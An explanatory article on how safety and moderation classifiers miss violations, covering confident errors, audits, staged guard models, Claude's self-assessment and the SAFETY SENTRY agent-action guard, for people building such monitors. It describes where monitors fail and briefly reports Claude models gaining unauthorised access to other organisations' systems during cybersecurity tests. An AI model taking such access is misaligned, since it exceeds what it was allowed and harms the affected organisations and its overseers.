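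Before the trial, Wu and colleagues also used the reviews to retrain the model. In each of four rounds, inspectors corrected predictions with high entropy and other typical failures, then returned 500 labelled samples. Accuracy rose from 69.8% to 77.2%, while a version without retraining stayed at about 69.9%. The researchers didn't compare this with retraining on 500 random samples per round. For future work, they suggest using conformal prediction to guarantee a maximum rate of missed violations.

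### When the aim is to find nearly every violation

In some reviews, a document counts as found only after a person has read it. Lawyers in a court case, for example, may have to hand over at least 80% of the documents relevant to a request. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows*, studied how to do this cheaply. Uncertainty sampling, which did well on Lewis and Gale's headlines, was often the more expensive choice for this task.

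They simulated reviews of 804,414 news articles, a random fifth of those articles, and 274,124 emails to and from Jeb Bush when he was governor of Florida. Each review started with one relevant document and continued in batches of 200. The program picked either the documents with the highest scores or the most uncertain ones, and retrained the classifier after every batch. If every review costs the same and this process continues until it has found 80% of the relevant documents, picking by highest score was much cheaper:

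| Collection | Saving from picking the highest scores instead of the most uncertain |
|---|---|
| All news articles | 61% |
| Bush emails | 47% |
| A fifth of the news articles | 42% |

With uncertainty sampling, reviewers spend much of their time on irrelevant documents. Reviewing them improves the classifier, but in this process nobody benefits from the improved classifier at the end.

The result can change if the review has two phases, in which expensive experts label the training documents and cheaper reviewers then work down the final ranking. When expert labels cost ten times as much, a two-phase review with uncertainty sampling cost 40% less on the full news collection than a one-phase review that picked the highest-scoring documents throughout. Most of that saving came from having two phases, since a two-phase review that picked the highest-scoring documents for training was slightly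 cheaper still. Between the two-phase reviews, uncertainty sampling was cheaper on average only on the full news collection, and only when relevant documents also took longer to read.

The cheaper method also depended on the type of document. For rare topics that were easy to recognise, a two-phase review with uncertainty sampling cost 83% more than one that selected the highest-scoring documents, even when expert labels cost the same as other labels. For common topics of medium difficulty, it cost 46% less when expert labels were ten times as expensive. Yang and colleagues explain that the better classifier has more chances to make up for its training cost when there are many relevant documents.

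The cost rule also supports reviewing the highest-scoring messages first when a platform lets only moderators remove messages. The system must then either let a message through, at an expected cost of 50p, or send it for review, at a cost of 1. A review saves 50p − 1, which grows with the score. For platforms with this policy, Kivlichan and colleagues suggest trying a mixture of highly toxic and highly uncertain comments.

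In the simulated legal reviews, all the documents already had labels, so it was clear exactly when the program had found 80% of the relevant ones. A real team has to estimate this from a random sample, and Yang and colleagues point out that both kinds of review need such a sample to meet the same statistical standard. When violations are rare, that sample has to be very large.

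## Errors made with high confidence

Ranking by uncertainty finds most of a good classifier's errors, but it puts the confident ones last. When Na's guard model passed on the least confident half of its cases for review, about a sixth of its errors were in the other half. Least confidence, margin and entropy all rank the message about the school photo below every message that scores between 0.03 and 0.97. Ranking by committee disagreement also puts it near the bottom if the members all give it a similar score, because they then show almost no disagreement.

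Labelling can also miss confident errors. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* gives the example of a model that recognises cats. A person checks only the photos the model classifies with low confidence, so nobody catches its confident mistakes. Researchers often call these errors "unknown unknowns".

A well-calibrated classifier can still make errors with high confidence. Suppose 10,000 messages score 0.03 and 300 of them are violations, as the score predicts. If 250 of those violations come from a group of 260 messages in which strangers mention where somebody's child will be, the classifier is wrong about almost the whole group. A developer who checked the calibration would find nothing wrong, because the violation rate among the other 9,740 messages is about 0.5%, which brings the overall rate down to 3%.

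### How confident errors arise

Training rewards a classifier for using anything that separates the two classes in the training data, even if it has little to do with the policy, so the classifier may come to rely on surface cues. Suppose a simple classifier adds up evidence word by word, and "lovely", "photo" and "daughter" each lower z, the output before the sigmoid, by 1.2. Together they give a z of −3.6 and a score of about 0.03. All three words are signs of a friendly chat about family, so the classifier has counted the same evidence three times. The sum leaves out the fact that a stranger knows where the child goes to school.

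*Safety Reconstructed* illustrates the problem in guard models. The team took a request about credit card details from XSTest, a public test set, and fed it to four guards a little at a time. For the guards that predict a verdict word, the phrase "credit card details" largely determined the verdict, and moving it within the request could reverse that verdict. These guards also became extremely confident when an alarming phrase appeared, even when the phrase was misleading. The team was promoting its own guard, which works differently, but others can easily repeat the test.

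Confident errors also arise when live messages differ from the training data. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, describe this mismatch as the typical cause. Many classifiers extend the trend they have learned to unfamiliar messages, which can therefore score far from 0.5. Suppose z = 2n − 3, where n is the number of insults in a message, and no training message had more than three. Scores in the training data then run from 0.05 to 0.95. If a moderator sends a colleague a list of ten banned insults, z is 17 and the score rounds to 1. The classifier is more confident about this harmless message than about any training message. A training set that covers only part of a violation, like the hate speech against a single religion in Silcock and Löwe's experiment, can instead produce confident misses.

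A classifier may also have learned a different policy from the one it is supposed to apply. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested a rule that forbids an AI model from agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if its answer contains nothing harmful. Under this rule, "Sure, I can help you with that" can be a violation. Llama Guard 3 and another classifier, Beaver, were trained to detect only harmful content. On one dataset, their recall was about 12 percentage points lower for this rule than for the rules they had been trained on. WildGuard, whose training included such a rule, had a recall of 91%. A classifier that confidently passes such a reply is correct under the policy it learned, so more training data labelled under that policy won't help.

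### Uncertainty when the traffic changes

Ideally, a classifier would become less certain as its inputs moved away from its training data, and more cases would go to reviewers when it became less reliable. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether this happens. They compared an ordinary network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks and several approximate Bayesian methods on images, newsgroup posts and online advertising data. They then gradually changed the test data. They distorted most of the images in 16 ways, at five strengths each. In the advertising data, they replaced a growing share of the category codes with random ones, much as codes appear and disappear over time.

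Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates both got worse as the data changed, whatever the method. Temperature scaling was well calibrated on the original and slightly distorted images, but its calibration error rose sharply with stronger distortion. On the changed advertising data, its Brier score was worse than with no correction.

Ensembles did best on most of the tests, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger one. Making a single network bigger didn't have the same effect. In the experiment closest to moderation, a small network learned to sort posts from ten newsgroups and then received posts from ten others, so every answer it gave for the new posts was wrong. Only the ensembles were consistently less certain about the unfamiliar posts. With any other method, many more errors could go unreviewed while the review queue stayed about the same length.

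*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found much the same with models that classify satellite images. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images did not improve calibration on images with heavy simulated cloud, where one model's expected calibration error was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. An ensemble helped only partly. Adding a Gaussian process classifier roughly halved the overconfidence while keeping accuracy about the same.

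Guard models are much larger than the networks in the 2019 experiments, which may help their calibration. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work by Wiles and colleagues in which larger models and more pre-training data tended to improve calibration on shifted data. But large guards can still be poorly calibrated on some models' responses. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu and colleagues tested guards on responses from ten language models. Llama Guard 2 had a calibration error of 5.8% on responses from Qwen and 39.4% on responses from Zephyr. Two other guards had an F1 of 100% on Qwen's responses, which suggests the sets were small, so the exact figures may not mean much. Still, an operator who switches to a new AI model should recheck the guard's scores, even if the guard hasn't changed.

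The usual calibration figures may not show errors made with high confidence. If a classifier gives 50 violations among 100,000 messages a score of 0.01, those 50 mistakes add at most 0.0005 to its expected calibration error. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found that three detectors screening input to language models gave the harmful inputs they missed an average probability of 0.99 to 1.00 of being harmless. One of the detectors had an overall calibration error of 0.06 but an error of 0.91 on harmful inputs.

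### Predicting errors from the classifier's internal state

A second, much smaller model can learn to predict when the classifier is wrong. Sandoval and Topcu's method, Regime-Conditional Verification, gives that model the classifier's internal state, a list of numbers that the network computes just before its verdict. The list has 4,096 numbers in both Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. Both guards started as general language models, and their further training on safety changed the verdict more than it changed the internal state. The internal state may therefore contain information that is relevant to the deployer's policy but not reflected in the verdict.

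The method has five steps:

1. Label a set of examples under the deployer's own policy.
2. Run the classifier on them, and record each verdict and internal state.
3. Train one probe on the examples that the classifier called safe and another on those it called unsafe. Each probe is a logistic regression that predicts whether the verdict is wrong.
4. Calibrate each probe on further labelled examples.
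5. In use, apply the probe that matches the verdict, and reverse the verdict if its probability of being wrong is above 0.5.

There are two probes because the same feature can be evidence against one verdict and for the other. A mention of a weapon makes a "safe" verdict more likely to be wrong and an "unsafe" verdict more likely to be right, but a single linear probe has to give it one weight for both. Separate probes increased agreement with the policy in all 60 paired comparisons that Sandoval and Topcu ran.

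The tests covered three classifiers and two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. The table shows the share of each classifier's missed violations that the probes caught. For comparison, it includes probes that received only the classifier's confidence score. The last column shows the share of harmless items that the system blocked before and after the internal-state probes corrected its verdicts.

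| Dataset and classifier | Caught using internal state | Caught using score only | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver | 81% | 70% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama Guard 3 | 70% | 22% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, WildGuard | 38% | 6% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| WildGuardMix, Beaver | 55% | 45% | 0.5% → 2.8% |
| WildGuardMix, Llama Guard 3 | 35% | 10% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuardMix, WildGuard | 29% | 3% | 3.8% → 2.6% |

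The probes that used only the score caught 10 to 48 percentage points fewer of the missed violations. Sandoval and Topcu explain that most of these violations had confident "safe" verdicts, whose scores carry little information. The gap was smallest for Beaver, perhaps because it outputs a continuous measure of harm instead of the probability of a verdict word. Probes that received only the words of the message and response also did worse, by at least 21 points, so the internal state contains information beyond the presence of suspicious words.

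This is the best evidence so far that a developer can detect many confident errors without knowing in advance what they look like. But the share of harmless items blocked rose in three of the six settings, and these rates would be unacceptable on ordinary traffic. In the first row of the table, violations that Beaver had missed made up about a fifth of all items. If a platform instead passed 100,000 messages containing only 50 violations, probes with the same error rates would catch about 40 violations and wrongly block roughly 7,000 more messages. Recalibrating the probes for rare violations would prevent most of these wrongful blocks, but the probes would also catch fewer violations.

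An AI judge, GPT-5-Nano, produced the reference labels by applying a written policy. When Sandoval and Topcu checked the corrected verdicts against human labels instead, agreement rose in four settings and fell in two. It fell most for WildGuard on WildGuardMix, from 98.7% to 95.7%, so by the human labels the corrections more than tripled its errors. The judge agreed with the human labels on only 93.0% of that dataset.

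The method also reverses verdicts instead of sending them to people. The same probabilities could order a review queue, which would let a person stop most of the wrongful blocks. Such a queue looks promising because the probes had an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96 for telling wrong verdicts from right ones, but Sandoval and Topcu didn't test one. Developers can't use the method with a classifier that is available only through an outside service, because the probes need access to the classifier's internal state.

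The average of the probes' estimates also gives a running error rate without new labels. To test it as an alarm, Sandoval and Topcu left one category of harm out of the probes' training, then mixed it into a stream of other items at a steadily rising rate. They did this ten times for each of ten categories. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of the stream, a far larger share than most real violations reach. A simpler alarm, which compared the distribution of the classifier's scores with earlier traffic, also detected all 100 changes, typically at 13.4%. It had no false alarms in 90 unchanged streams, while the probes had 14. The internal state is therefore much more useful for correcting individual verdicts than for detecting changes in traffic.

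After an alarm, the team labelled new items and retrained the probes. The new probes met the earlier standard, to within five percentage points, in 79 of the 100 cases and typically needed 600 labels, including those used to check the result. But recall improved in only 44 of those 79 cases. In the other 35, the old probes had already been good enough.

### Random audits

Probes learn from errors that somebody has already labelled. A random audit of the messages a classifier has passed doesn't require any idea of where the errors are, but it takes a lot of work. If 0.05% of the passed messages are violations, 2,000 random checks find one on average. If the auditors find none, they can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 0.15%, three times the true rate. To estimate the rate to within a fifth of its value, they would need about 96 violations and therefore 192,000 checks. At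 ten seconds each, the checks would take more than 500 hours.

A good classifier's errors are harder to find because there are fewer of them. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost consider web pages of which 0.1% contain hate speech, and a classifier that correctly labels 95% of the pages in each class. An auditor who reads pages at random must read about 20,000 to find one page of hate speech that the classifier missed, and about 1,000 of those will be false alarms. Reading only the pages that the classifier passed avoids the false alarms but still takes about 19,000 pages.

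### Weighted sampling at Pinterest

An audit can find more violations with the same number of labels if it samples risky items more often and corrects for this afterwards. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year. It estimates prevalence, the share of all views that went to content violating a given policy. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its weight:

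weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

The risk score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how much views and the risk score affect the weight, and the small constant ε keeps every weight above zero. With both exponents at 1, the weight is essentially views times score. With γ at 0, the score has no effect.

Suppose two pictures each had 1,000 views and have scores of 0.50 and 0.01. Their weights are about 500 and 10, so the system is 50 times as likely to draw the first. To compensate, it divides the views of each drawn item by p, the item's chance of selection:

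estimated prevalence = Σ views/p for drawn violations / Σ views/p for all drawn items

The second picture therefore counts 50 times as much when the system draws it. A developer needs the same correction when measuring error rates on labels from active learning, except that here every chance of selection is known from the start. The correction removes the bias no matter how bad the scores are, although poor scores make the estimate less precise.

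Dobi and colleagues found 6.0 to 11.4 times as many violations in three policy areas as with sampling by views alone, using the same number of labels. If the audit described above improved by the same factor, finding one violation would take 175 to 330 labels instead of 2,000.

However, most of the extra violations will have high scores. A picture that scores 0.01 is less likely to enter this sample than a sample drawn by views alone. Weighted sampling therefore measures how common violations are more efficiently, but it collects fewer confident errors. A team that wants examples of these errors should also draw a plain random sample from the low-scoring items.

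Confident errors can also make the estimate jump, because each one counts for so much. Dobi and colleagues acknowledge that a few such items can dominate a day's figure when violations are rare. They monitor this with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σa)² / Σa², where a = views/p

If 99 of 100 labelled items have a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 99, the effective sample size is about 4. The team reduces the resulting noise by averaging over seven days and collecting 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy. It can then reliably detect week-to-week changes in prevalence of 5% to 6.5%.

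Pinterest can afford this because a language model does the labelling, which reduces the cost per label by about 95%. On items that policy experts had labelled, its F1 was within about 0.5% of human reviewers'. Even so, small labelling errors matter when violations are rare. Suppose the true rate is 0.05% and the language model recognises 90% of violations but also wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless items. The measured rate will be about 0.145%, nearly three times the true one. A standard formula corrects for this:

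corrected rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Here r is the share of violations that the language model recognises and f is its false-positive rate. With the right values of r and f, the formula gives a corrected rate of 0.05%. But if people estimate f from 10,000 harmless items, they will find about ten errors, give or take three. With seven errors the corrected rate is 0.083%, and with 13 it is 0.017%. Dobi and colleagues describe this correction as optional and prefer to monitor the labelling errors separately.

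A language model may make the same confident mistakes as the classifier. If both label the message about the school photo as friendly, the audit will count it as harmless. Pinterest has people check a random part of the daily sample, which can reveal such mistakes, but at a rate of 0.05% they will rarely find one.

### Paying people to beat the classifier

People who are looking for a classifier's mistakes can find them much faster than auditors who read at random. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost tried this in 2011 on two classifiers meant to keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech or adult content. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, submitted addresses of pages they thought the classifier would get wrong. They earned one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each real error. People the researchers trusted then judged whether the classifier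 had been wrong.

In the first version, workers had to wait for a judge before they knew whether they had succeeded, so the team changed the system to show them the classifier's verdict immediately. Workers then sent in mostly harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those are much easier to find than hate speech it has missed. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The team then split the task in two, one for each type of error, and paid more for mistakes the classifier made with higher confidence, up to the full 50 cents for those made with nearly 100% confidence.

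The comparison was a standard audit, in which students checked equal numbers of pages from each range of scores.

| Classifier | Errors among pages from the standard audit | Errors among pages from paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | 25% |

The kind of error matters more than the number, since an audit that sampled only the most uncertain pages would also find plenty of errors. A quarter of the errors the workers found were offensive pages that the classifier had labeled harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most of the errors in the standard audit were near misses. The hate speech errors also cost little to find, at most about 51 cents each in payments to workers at a success rate of 27%. That figure excludes the judges' time and small bonuses for pages that the classifier got right with low confidence.

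Attenberg and colleagues also checked whether the workers had found real weaknesses or just odd pages. They trained a new model on some of the workers' finds and tested it on the rest. The model did well, so the finds must have had something in common. But it did badly on the errors from the standard audit, and a model trained on the audit errors did badly on the workers' finds. The two methods seem to reveal different weaknesses, so a developer who uses only one will miss some.

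The results don't show how often the classifier is wrong, because nobody knows how the workers' choices relate to ordinary traffic. Adding many of the pages they chose to the training data could also distort the classifier, a danger that Attenberg and colleagues mention but didn't study. The classifiers were far simpler than today's guard models, whose errors may be harder to find.

*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* proposes a way to direct workers, who otherwise find only the mistakes that occur to them. An algorithm finds simple rules that approximate the model's confident predictions, and each worker gets a rule to challenge. For a harassment classifier, a rule might be that messages praising a family photo are harmless. A worker looking for an exception could well think of the message about the school photo. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification*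 describes a public contest in 2020 that used a similar idea without the rules. The organisers rewarded participants for finding images in a large public collection that current models misclassified.

### Appeals and reports

Users can also point out errors, but mainly wrongful removals, because someone whose harmless post disappears has a reason to complain and someone whose threat gets through does not. Attenberg and colleagues similarly contrast credit card fraud, which the customer eventually notices, with a page of hate speech that a classifier has passed, which may never be discovered.

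Article 20 of the EU's 2022 Digital Services Act requires online platforms other than small ones to let users contest moderation decisions. Users must be able to complain electronically and free of charge for at least six months after the decision. The platform must reverse the decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, and it can't decide complaints by automated means alone. Appeals are valuable for confident false alarms because a person can then review a post that scored 0.99 and would never have fallen inside a review band.

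Article 20 also covers people who reported content that the platform then decided to leave up. Their complaints can reveal missed violations, but only if someone has noticed the content and reported it. The mother who receives the message about the school photo may report it, but the buyers who understand "glimmers" won't, and neither will a user who asked an AI model for something forbidden and got it. Dobi and colleagues note that reports are incomplete partly because some users don't report content they were looking for. At Pinterest, prevalence correlated only weakly with the number of confirmed reports.

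The share of appeals that succeed does not show how often blocks are wrong. Suppose a platform blocks 1,000 posts, 200 of them wrongly. If 20% of the wrongly blocked users appeal and 5% of the others do, there are 40 appeals from each group. Half of all appeals succeed if each is decided correctly, although only a fifth of the blocks were wrong. Measuring the true share requires checking a random sample of blocked posts. This takes fewer checks than an audit of passed messages, because 100 checks would find about 20 errors.

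## Safety classifiers arranged in stages

A large language model can catch violations that a small classifier misses, but running it on every conversation with an AI system is expensive. Developers therefore screen in stages. A cheap check examines every conversation, a stronger model examines the ones the check forwards, and people read some of those that remain.

The stages can run while the user waits, when they can still stop an answer, or afterwards on stored conversations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes blocking interventions from asynchronous monitoring in describing how the company monitors its own use of Claude.

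### What the second stage never receives

Suppose 100,000 conversations include 100 violations. The first stage catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations, so it forwards 90 violations and 999 harmless conversations. Only about 8% of the forwarded conversations are violations. If the second stage recognises 95% of the violations it receives, the whole system catches 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of all violations.

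The second stage can remove false alarms, but it can't recover a violation that the first stage let through. If the first stage catches 90% of violations, even a perfect second stage would leave the system's recall at 90%.

The 95% has to be the second stage's recall on forwarded violations, which are probably easier than average because the first stage already flagged them. A developer who measures the second stage's recall on all violations and multiplies it by the first stage's recall will tend to underestimate the system's recall. Measuring the second stage's false-alarm rate on all harmless conversations will tend to underestimate the system's false alarms, because the harmless conversations that reach the second stage are the ones that look harmful. If the second stage wrongly confirms 10% of those, people receive about 185 conversations, of which 46% are violations. That is still a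 much better queue than the first stage's 1,089 flags.

If the first check costs 1 per conversation and the second costs 50, the staged system costs about 154,000, compared with 5 million for running the stronger model on everything. A developer could use some of the savings to lower the first threshold. Suppose the first stage then catches 99% of violations but flags 10% of harmless conversations. The total cost rises to about 604,000, still only 12% of the 5 million, and the system's recall rises to 94%. People will also have more cases to review, unless the second stage clears nearly all the extra harmless conversations.

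A low threshold burdens users more when the classifier blocks conversations instead of forwarding them. Anthropic accepted this drawback when it launched its model Claude Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the alternative was to delay the model until the company made much more progress on its safeguards.

Anthropic also used two stages to search its own records after Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts in which the company thought Claude could have had internet access. The scan had missed another set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident.

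Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and sent 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. This scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four again is only weak evidence of high recall. If the incidents were independent, a scan that catches half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. They weren't independent, because they all happened in tests built by the same partner. Anthropic also knew about them before the wider scan.

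### Forwarding what looks harmful or what looks uncertain

A first stage can forward the conversations that look harmful, or it can decide the clear cases itself and forward only the uncertain ones. The table shows both policies for 100,000 conversations with calibrated scores.

| First-stage score | Conversations | Violations | Forward what looks harmful | Forward what looks uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
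| 0.99 | 40 | 40 | Second stage | Block |
| 0.50 | 60 | 30 | Second stage | Second stage |
| 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 | Let through | Second stage |
| 0.0001 | 98,900 | 10 | Let through | Let through |

This comparison assumes that the second stage makes no mistakes. If the first stage forwards the conversations that look harmful, the second stage receives 100 conversations and the system catches 70 violations. If it forwards the ones that look uncertain instead, the second stage receives 1,060 conversations and the system catches 90 violations, 40 of which the first stage blocks on its own.

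If the second stage can handle only 100 conversations, the difference nearly disappears. Under the uncertainty policy, the second stage would review the 60 conversations at 0.50 and 40 of those at 0.02, which together contain about 31 violations. With the 40 automatic blocks, the system catches about 71.

If the first stage isn't allowed to block anything, it should forward the conversations with the highest scores first, as on platforms where only moderators can remove messages. Forwarding 100 uncertain conversations instead would catch only 31 violations and miss the 40 most obvious ones. Forwarding the highest scores also ensures that every confident false alarm is checked again, whereas the uncertainty policy blocks it immediately.

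If the first stage can block inputs, the cost rule for human review also applies to forwarding inputs to a stronger model, with the cost of a model call replacing the cost of a review. A call costs much less than a review, so the band of scores to forward should be much wider than the band for reviewers.

Neither policy finds the ten violations that scored 0.0001, so the operator would still need random audits.

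### Cheaper first stages

A separate classifier has to read the whole conversation that the AI model has just read. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic estimated that using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to screen the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet would raise the cost of running the system by about 25%. The researchers then tried to reuse computations the larger model was already performing. Their best method added only as much computation as one of the network's many layers, and detected slightly more than a separate classifier that added about 25%. They caution that the figures need checking against attackers who adapt to the new method.

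*Run One, Get Two* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that run on a user's own machine. While a model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them for each new word. The safety check reads from the same cache. The check added 4.0% to the running time for short conversations and 2.8% for long ones, since the time it took stayed nearly constant. Sharing the cache didn't make the check less accurate. Its F1 on complete responses was 81.4%, compared with 81.2% for a version with its own cache.

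The check can also run while the model is still writing. With its false-alarm rate limited to 5%, it detected 83.5% of harmful responses this way. A version trained without labels for individual tokens (words or parts of words) detected only 19.9%, although its F1 on complete responses was about the same. A developer who wants to stop responses midway therefore has to test the check on partial responses. If one response in 1,000 were a violation, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean that fewer than 2% of flagged responses were actual violations.

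Another option that needs little compute is a probe. Sandoval and Topcu trained probes to predict a guard model's errors from its internal state, but a probe can also detect harmful content from the internal state of the AI model itself. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both now use systems with a probe as the first stage.

### Anthropic's self-assessment

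Anthropic also has Claude assess its own conversations. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking it to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude's answer covers five points:

- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
- what kind of harm it involves
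- a priority score for human review
- whether Claude refused
- a one-sentence explanation

The conversation is already in the KV cache, so each assessment requires only the instruction and a few tokens of output. Business Today reports that the system has been running since June 2026 on a large share of Claude's traffic. It flags conversations for offline investigation but doesn't block anything; Anthropic's other safeguards do that. Users don't see the assessments.

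On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier (a language model given written instructions for the task) had flagged as potentially harmful. It flagged 94% of the high-priority ones, and its false-positive rate was 1%.

The 78% therefore measures agreement with another model, not recall on real violations. Suppose there are 1,000 violations and the stronger classifier flags 900 of them, with no false alarms. Self-assessment flags 78% of those, or 702. It may also flag any number of the 100 that the stronger classifier missed, so its true recall could be anywhere from about 70% to 80%. If some of the stronger classifier's flags are wrong, the range is wider.

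The comparison may also be too harsh in one respect. If the 1% comes from the same comparison, any real violation that only self-assessment flagged counts as a false positive. Zhang and colleagues say the system has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified, so some such violations probably exist.

The gap between 78% and 94% suggests that most of the missed conversations were less serious. If a fifth of the stronger classifier's flags were high-priority, for example, self-assessment caught about 74% of the rest. Some of the missed conversations may be borderline under the policy, and two careful human readers might also disagree about them.

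Even a false-positive rate of 1% can produce far more flags than people can read. Suppose the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 conversations in a million. Self-assessment would flag 780 of them and about 9,990 others, so only 7% of its flags would match the stronger classifier's. The priority score matters more than the flag because it can determine which of these 10,770 conversations a person sees first. The 94% figure is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many low-risk conversations also receive high priority scores.

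Zhang and colleagues expect the assessments to improve as the models do, because the same model does both jobs. This could also be a weakness, since a model that answered a harmful request because it didn't recognise the harm may miss it again, although a direct question about safety could well help. Their comparison with a separate classifier tests for this only partly, because the classifier may miss some of the same harms.

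### Asking before an agent acts

An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools, for example by sending an email or deleting a file. Some of these actions can't be undone, so offline review comes too late for them. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) presents a guard that examines each action an agent proposes and either lets it run, asks a person or refuses. The guard asks when an action might be acceptable but something is unclear, such as which of two files with the same name to delete. It refuses actions such as leaking internal data, whatever the user wants.

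The guard assigns a probability to each decision. If "refuse" has the highest probability, the guard refuses. Otherwise it compares the other two:

q = p(run) / (p(run) + p(ask))

The guard lets the action run if q is at least the threshold τ, and otherwise asks. Suppose the probabilities are 0.60 for running, 0.30 for asking and 0.10 for refusing. Then q is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30), or about 0.67, so the guard asks at a threshold of 0.68 but lets the action run at 0.50. An operator can therefore make the guard more or less cautious by changing τ, without retraining the guard.

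The formula is flawed because it ignores the probability of refusal unless that is the highest of the three. If the probabilities are 0.50 for running, 0.05 for asking and 0.45 for refusing, q is 0.91. At a threshold of 0.68, the action runs without a question, even though refusal was almost as probable as running. A safer rule would compare p(run) alone with the threshold, so that a high probability of refusal would at least lead to a question.

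Chen and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter guard on 7,767 labelled actions and tested it on 1,436 others. About half of the actions came from agents working in real office software, including file sharing and health records, and the rest came from public benchmarks. Two language models labelled each action using a list of 14 patterns. The researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set, for which they report 92% human agreement.

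| Guard | Accuracy | Harmful actions refused | Asked when it should have run the action | Ran the action when it should have asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFETY SENTRY | 91.0% | 92.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 82.1% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 52.0% | 8.3% | 27.5% |

The larger models had no training on these labels, so part of the gap is due to SAFETY SENTRY having learned this team's labeling criteria. On an email service that the team had left out of training, SAFETY SENTRY's accuracy was 85.4% and Claude Opus 4.7's was 80.8%. That test had only 198 actions, so the difference is nine actions.

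The rate of missed questions, meaning actions the guard ran when it should have asked, also seems unstable. It was 16.0% when the team retrained the guard with its default settings for a separate comparison, and 14.7% when the original guard reviewed actions from the same kind of agent that had produced its training data. The 5.0% in the table may therefore be a favourable result.

The team chose the threshold of 0.68 on the test set. This inflated the guard's results only a little, since a threshold of 0.65, chosen on separate data, gave almost the same results. But the best threshold for each service ranged from 0.38 for customer support tickets to 0.78 for a password manager. An operator would need labelled examples from each service to set it well.

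In the test set, 38% of the actions should run, 34% need a question and 28% should be refused. Most real agents do far more routine work. Suppose that of 1,000 actions, 950 should run and 40 need a question. At the error rates in the table, the guard would ask roughly 48 unnecessary questions and at most 38 useful ones. On the email service, it asked a question for 16.5% of the actions it should have run, which would mean 157 unnecessary questions and at most 37 useful ones. Chen and colleagues warn that frequent interruptions teach users to approve alerts without reading them, and their guard could still have this effect.

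The right decision can also depend on the user, so a guard that judges only the action will check with some people too often and others too rarely. Chen and colleagues gave SAFETY SENTRY short notes about users' preferences, such as a request to confirm anything irreversible. They tested it on pairs of cases in which the note changed the correct decision. SAFETY SENTRY was right in 88.4% of cases without the note and 87.0% with it, while Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 72.5% to 56.5%. In a separate test, contradictory or outdated notes reduced SAFETY SENTRY's accuracy from 87% to 81%.

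Checking every action also slows the agent down. SAFETY SENTRY took 1.57 seconds per step, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent itself. Llama Guard 3 took 0.15 seconds on the same hardware, but it gives only a verdict, while SAFETY SENTRY also writes a reason and, if needed, a question for the user. A faster check could come first and pass clearly harmless actions, but the system would then also miss any harmful actions that the faster check passed by mistake.

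### Which flagged cases people read

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises a review in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which gives some details of what staff read after an automated scan. About 50,000 contractors had access to Claude without its usual biological weapons filters and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off logging for review, so no later stage could examine this traffic at the time.

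Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Staff read 92 of them (about 8%), made up of all 62 that came from neither red-teaming nor Anthropic's own teams and a random sample of 30 from red-teaming.

It makes sense to treat red-teaming separately, because red-teamers write dangerous requests as part of their job, to find weaknesses in the model. A flag on one of their transcripts is therefore weak evidence of what they intended. But the random sample included only 30 transcripts, so even if all of them were legitimate, nearly 10% of the flagged red-team transcripts could still have been real threats, at 95% confidence. This is plausible, since the risk report acknowledges that many of the companies that vetted the contractors had inadequate screening.

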